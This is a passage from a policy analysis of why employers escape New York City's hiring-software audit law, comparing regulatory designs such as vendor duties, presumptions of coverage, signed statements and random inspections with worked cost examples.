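The Danish tax study appears twice because only part of it was an experiment. People weren't randomly assigned to earn wages or run a business, and those who choose self-employment may be more willing to cheat. Third-party reporting probably still explains most of the gap in evasion, since people can't easily hide wages that the tax office already knows about. But the study doesn't show how much evasion would fall if a government extended third-party reporting to a new kind of income, let alone to the use of hiring software.

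Of these results, only the filing rates in Gujarat both come from an experiment and show whether firms accepted that a rule covered them. But the estimated effect on those rates is imprecise. Allowing for chance, the new system could have changed the share of plants that filed by anywhere from −12 to +4 percentage points in the first year, and from −2 to +15 in the second.

DCWP could copy the Danish letters at little cost. It could write to a random half of the employers that have posted no audit report, warn them that it may inspect their hiring software, and count how many in each half post a report within six months. Any sizeable difference would be due to the letters, although some of the new reports might come from employers that the law does not cover.

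## Which designs would cover the firms a legislator has in mind?

If warning letters brought in hundreds of audit reports, New York might not need a new law. That result would suggest that employers stay outside the hiring law because nobody checks them, and that it hardly matters who first decides whether the law applies.

### Would more inspectors be enough?

The case for blaming enforcement has four premises:

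1. An employer's first decision is not final, because the city can challenge it.
2. An inspector who examines an employer's hiring will usually reach the right answer.
3. If inspections are frequent enough, wrongly opting out costs more than complying.
4. New York has inspected hardly anyone, so its missing audit reports are poor evidence about self-assessment.

If all four are true, the city needs more inspectors and can leave the law as it is. The State Comptroller seems to have reasoned this way, since the recommendations that Timko and Schmidt list would change how DCWP handles complaints and investigations, but not the definition of an AEDT. *Auditing Work* blames that definition for much of the law's failure, but also calls enforcement "a primary driver of compliance".

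The city can challenge an employer's decision. Kelley and Rogers (2025), who think local AI laws have fallen short, write that DCWP has no authority to start an investigation, but the Comptroller's auditors concluded that it does. It is also true that the city has inspected hardly anyone, but the other two premises are weaker.

Inspectors have to find non-compliant employers before they can correct them. Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, warns employers that non-compliance is "often detectable only through structured reviews rather than individual complaints". The Comptroller's auditors suggested following up federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints. That would find employers who already face a case or complaint, but miss those whose rejected applicants never suspected that software was involved.

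The inspector then has to establish how much the ranking counted. Suppose she visits the retailer in June to ask about interviews in January. The retailer shows her a written policy that gives the ranking a third of the weight, and its recruiters remember following it. She can test the policy against the scores and outcomes if the retailer kept them all. She can't contradict it without any records, and New York's law doesn't require an employer that considers itself outside the law to keep them. An inspector in the EU would have an easier job with the vendor of the ranking program, because the vendor's brochures show what the program is for.

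Frequent inspections can also be expensive. In the earlier calculation, the bank saves money by declaring itself out of scope unless p × s exceeds 7.3 per cent, where p is the chance of a check and s is the chance that the checker finds the bank in scope. If s is 50 per cent, the city has to check 14.6 per cent of employers a year. With 10,000 employers and five working days per check, that takes about 33 full-time officials. A clearer test that raised s to 90 per cent would cut this to about 18 officials.

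Those figures assume the maximum penalty of $547,500. If the bank expects a fine for only 30 days, or $45,000, it would lose $22,500 on average even if an inspection were certain. Complying costs $40,000, so more inspectors would not change its decision.

An authority can therefore correct wrong self-assessments through inspection if it can find the firm and the scope test depends on facts that leave evidence. Several of the designs below are meant to create those conditions.

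### Seven designs

Each design changes at least one term in the bank's calculation: the compliance cost (C), the chance of a check (p), the chance that the checker finds the tool in scope (s) or the penalty (F). No design directly lowers the legal exposure (L) from publishing a bad result.

| Design | What it changes | Exit it leaves open | Who pays | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broader test based on use | Raises s and covers more firms | Changing the software's output so that it no longer counts as a score | Employers whose tools matter little | Illinois has such a test, but its effect on coverage is unknown |
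| Presumption of coverage | Raises s | Staying silent, or preparing a file to rebut it | Employers that use ranking software | Uber's defeat in Amsterdam; mixed results from employment law |
| Signed statement of non-coverage | Raises p, and F for false statements | Stock reasons and lies | Mostly firms outside the rule | A few voluntary statements in New York |
| Registration of exemptions | Raises p | Deciding one step earlier that no exemption is necessary | Firms that claim the exemption | None until the EU's duty begins |
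| Duties on vendors | Lowers C, and raises p if vendors name customers | Software built in-house, general chatbots | Vendors, then their customers | Danish tax reporting, by analogy |
| Random inspection with access to records | Raises p | Keeping no records | The authority and the firms it visits | Danish tax audits, by analogy |
| Binding advance rulings | Moves s close to 0 or 1 | Not asking | The authority, or applicants through a fee | Decisions on gatekeepers, for a few large firms |

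Only the broader test changes which firms the rule covers. The other designs help an authority or the public find firms that already meet the scope test. If New York's council meant to cover the insurer, whose ranking counts for 45 per cent of the decision, no register or inspection would bring it into scope under DCWP's present rule. It would still be missed even if the coverage rate reached 100 per cent.

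### A test that ignores the weights

*Null Compliance* proposes that the law cover any system that turns job seekers' data into a simplified score or ranking, regardless of how it was built or how the employer claims to use it. The bank, the retailer, the insurer and the charity would then all need an audit. An inspector would only have to show that recruiters received a ranking, and an invoice and a screenshot might be enough.

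A law that ignores how a system was built would stop employers from using a technical definition to avoid it, but it would also cover a spreadsheet that adds ten points for a degree, and could oblige a small firm to audit that spreadsheet. Employers could still avoid the law by changing the output. If a chatbot replaces a score of 82 with a paragraph that calls the applicant "an excellent match", it arguably produces no simplified score, though a recruiter can still sort applicants by the wording. The legislator would therefore have to cover written recommendations as well.

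A broad definition can still be easy to escape if its limits are unclear, because a firm near the edge can argue that it falls outside. FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the EU's fundamental rights agency based on interviews with developers, sellers and users of AI, warns that the AI Act's broad definitions could introduce loopholes. "Any software that ranks applicants" is also broad, but its limits are clearer, so firms have less room to argue.

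Connecticut takes a different approach. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, the state's new act will require employers, from October 2027, to give notice if AI output will be "a substantial factor" in an employment decision or materially influence it. Washington Legal Foundation traces the framework to laws such as New York's. Applicants in Connecticut will have the same difficulty seeing how much a score counted.

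Some legislators want narrower rules. In July 2026 the EU tightened its definition of a "safety component", which decides whether AI inside a product such as a machine is high-risk. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces the reasoning that the old definition was unclear and risked making more systems high-risk than their dangers justified. The new definition excludes AI that only assists users, adds convenience or improves performance, which should settle many easy cases. But it also depends on whether the provider intends the system to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, so the provider still makes the first judgment in harder cases.

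### Making the firm give reasons

Under a presumption of coverage like Colorado's, the retailer would have to show that its ranking had little effect on its decisions. If its recruiters spent one minute per applicant noting their reasons, 2,000 applications would take about 33 hours. The retailer can afford that, and the notes give an inspector the necessary record. But the retailer has to produce them only if somebody asks, and a large employer with good lawyers will have better records than a small one that treats applicants the same way.

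New York could go further and require every employer that uses hiring software but considers itself outside the law to publish a signed statement of its reasons. Some employers have already voluntarily published similar notices, saying that they did not rely on AEDTs alone. That reason is not enough to put them outside the law, but nobody could have spotted the mistake if they had not published it.

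A useful statement would contain facts, such as the product's name, the stage at which recruiters see its output, each criterion and its weight, and the number of applicants the software scored. A named executive would sign it after making reasonable enquiries, so the bank could no longer avoid asking its recruiters how they use the ranking. The city could fine an employer more easily for a false statement of fact than for a mistaken legal opinion.

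The executive may still get the facts wrong. New York City's agencies report their AI tools to the city, but the inventory remains incomplete, according to Route Fifty. Riehle's account of FRA's study says the agency considers self-assessments by AI providers and deployers often insufficient, because firms lack knowledge or may do only the minimum. Both problems would also affect signed statements.

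The AI Act already requires a similar filing from providers that claim the Article 6(3) exemption, but not from those that decide their system has no use on the Act's high-risk list. The EU could close part of this gap by requiring any vendor that sells AI to personnel departments to register its product or explain why the list does not cover it. This rule would not require makers of spam filters or video games to file anything.

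Firms should all file their documents in one place. *Null Compliance* and *Auditing Work* both recommend a central repository for New York's bias audits. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected the 116 audits they knew to have been public between July 2023 and early November 2024, and report "extensive challenges" in finding, archiving and reading them. A repository would have spared them much of that work and shown DCWP which employers had failed to renew their audits. It would not list employers that had never accepted that the law applied to them, so the statements of non-coverage should be filed there too.

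### Vendors, inspectors and rulings

*Auditing Work* recommends that lawmakers consider placing audit duties on vendors or hiring platforms in future laws. One of its interviewees wanted vendors to publish the audits of every employer that uses their tools. An audit paid for by the vendor lowers C for the employer, and a published list of customers raises p. Some vendors already pay for audits, although the law does not cover them. Five of the 19 audits that researchers found in the law's first weeks came from vendors. These vendors may have expected good results, so they are weak evidence of how others would react.

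A vendor's audit also can't fully replace the employer's. The ranking program might select men and women at equal rates across a hundred customers but at very different rates at the bank, because the bank's applicants or job descriptions differ. New York City would also struggle to enforce duties against vendors based elsewhere, so this design suits a state or the EU better than a city.

Random inspections reach employers nobody has complained about. DCWP refused to set up a process for finding such employers, but it has since gained staff, money and a research division. WilmerHale notes that the department may first contact a company with a request for information, and advises companies to decide in advance which records to preserve. Although most of that advice concerns consumer law, it suggests that a credible threat of inspection leads some firms to keep better records. A duty to keep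 records would be more reliable, provided it applied to everyone who uses ranking software, which Colorado's does not.

Inspectors find more violations per visit if they follow leads, but they need a random sample to estimate how common violations are. An authority could reasonably use most of its visits to follow leads and the rest for a small random sample.

With binding advance rulings, an employer describes its hiring procedure and the authority says in writing whether the rule covers it. The answer binds the authority for as long as the description remains true. A borderline employer that learns it isn't covered could then stop paying for audits the rule doesn't require. But an employer that suspects it is covered has little reason to ask, so rulings would probably reduce over-compliance more than they raised the coverage rate. Publishing the rulings without names would help more, because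 other employers could no longer claim to be unsure how the rule applies to the same facts.

The closest thing to a binding answer on classification in the amended AI Act is the regulatory sandbox, in which a firm develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the AI Office may now set up a sandbox for the systems it supervises, with priority for smaller firms. Supervised testing could help a start-up understand its position, but it is not a binding answer. The European Parliament's abandoned 2023 plan, which would have given authorities three months to object to a claimed exemption, came closer to providing one.

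### The bank's $40,000 again

In this illustrative example, the bank at present faces $40,000 in compliance cost and legal exposure (C + L), a 10 per cent chance of a check, a 50 per cent chance of losing if checked (s), and a maximum penalty of $547,500. A duty on vendors would cut C + L to $25,000, because the vendor would supply the audit. A presumption of coverage would instead raise s to 80 per cent.

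| | C + L | Expected penalty | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present rule | $40,000 | $27,375 | Opting out, by $12,625 |
| Vendor supplies the audit | $25,000 | $27,375 | Complying, by $2,375 |
| Presumption of coverage | $40,000 | $43,800 | Complying, by $3,800 |

The vendor will probably recover the cost of its audit by charging more for the software. The bank then pays for the audit whether or not it treats itself as covered, so the audit no longer gives it a reason to opt out.

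If the bank expects to pay fines for only 30 days, opting out is far cheaper than complying under either design. The expected penalty is $2,250 with the vendor's audit and $3,600 with the presumption. Even if the city adopted both designs, it would have to check 69 per cent of employers each year to make complying cheaper.

A safe harbour would change L instead. If a legislature barred plaintiffs from using published audits in court, more employers would publish them, but rejected applicants would lose some of their best evidence. A compromise might protect only employers that correct a bad ratio within, say, six months.

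### A thousand employers and a hundred inspections

Suppose 1,000 employers in a city use hiring software, and the law covers 300 of them. Only 50 employers declare that they are covered, all correctly, so the coverage rate is 50 out of 300, or 17 per cent. The other 950 sign statements that the law does not cover them, and 250 of those statements are wrong.

The city knows only two of these figures, the 50 and the 950. It inspects 100 of the 950 employers, chosen at random. Since 26 per cent of the statements are wrong, inspectors should find about 26 wrong ones, though chance could easily make that 18 or 34. Scaled up, the result suggests that between 171 and 323 of the 950 statements are wrong, and that the coverage rate is between 13 and 23 per cent. This estimate is rough, but no regulator has even a rough one for any of the laws discussed here. It would end null compliance for the group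 as a whole, though not for any employer that the inspectors didn't visit.

Correcting 26 employers raises the coverage rate only from 17 to 25 per cent. Most of any improvement has to come from the other 224, who now know that the city inspects. Each of the 950 had a 10.5 per cent chance of a visit. If inspectors recognise nine in ten covered employers, a covered employer that signs a wrong statement faces an expected penalty of about $51,900 at the maximum fine, which is more than the $40,000 cost of complying. If they recognise only half, the expected penalty falls to about $28,800, and opting out is still cheaper than complying.

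A vague test would also inflate the estimate. If inspectors recognised half of the covered employers, they would find 13 wrong statements, and the city would put the coverage rate at about 29 per cent, well above the true rate.

The statements help inspectors choose whom to visit. Suppose 550 employers state that they use ranking software but give it too little weight to count, and 400 state that they have no ranking software. If 200 of the 250 wrong statements are in the group of 550, inspectors who visited 100 of those employers would find about 36 wrong statements. For the 400, the city could compare the statements with vendors' customer lists and visit only the employers listed. Inspection also gives employers a reason to read their statements carefully before signing, because without it they could copy their reasons from a law firm's template and never think about them again.

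### What wider coverage costs

The 700 employers that are rightly outside the law get nothing from their paperwork. If each statement takes four hours of a manager's time at $75 an hour, together they spend $210,000, which seems tolerable. But if the city asked all of its employers for a statement, and there were 50,000, the 49,700 outside the law would spend $14.9 million, or nearly $50,000 for each of the 300 that the law covers. The duty should therefore apply only to employers that use software to score or rank people. Employers would have to judge this for themselves too, but the city could check their answers against a vendor's customer list.

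Businesses have reason to doubt that such duties will stay small. In July 2026, before the AI Act's main high-risk duties had begun, the EU's legislators acknowledged that the Act's compliance burden was "heavier than expected" and blamed this on delays.

Some employers would also declare themselves covered to be safe. If 70 of the 700 did so and paid $20,000 each for an audit, they would spend $1.4 million that the law did not require. *Null Compliance* identifies some public benefit in this, because applicants learn more about the software, but these declarations also make the number of covered employers harder to estimate. Advance rulings would do more to prevent unnecessary declarations than to catch evaders.

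Inspectors are the scarcest resource. A hundred visits at five days each take 500 working days, or a year's work for a little over two full-time officials. Colorado's first-year budget of 0.4 of a post would pay for about 20 visits, in which officials would find five wrong statements in this example. Reading the statements takes much less time. At 15 minutes each, one official could read all 950 in about 30 working days. DCWP's record with published audits suggests that reading alone is not enough, so the form should ask for figures that an official can compare. For example, an official would have reason to visit an employer that says the software's ranking counts for a third of its decision but interviewed exactly the 20 people the software ranked highest.

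Employers may respond by giving up software that helps them, as one in the Cornell study did for its New York jobs. A hospital group with hundreds of thousands of applications can't easily do that, and if it did, tired recruiters might treat applicants less consistently than the software had. *Null Compliance* observes that less use of algorithms means less algorithmic bias by definition, but nobody knows whether overall discrimination would rise or fall. It suggests requiring employers to report on the alternative to the software as well. That would be expensive, since employers would have to measure how their recruiters treat each group, but it would stop them from avoiding scrutiny by switching the software off.
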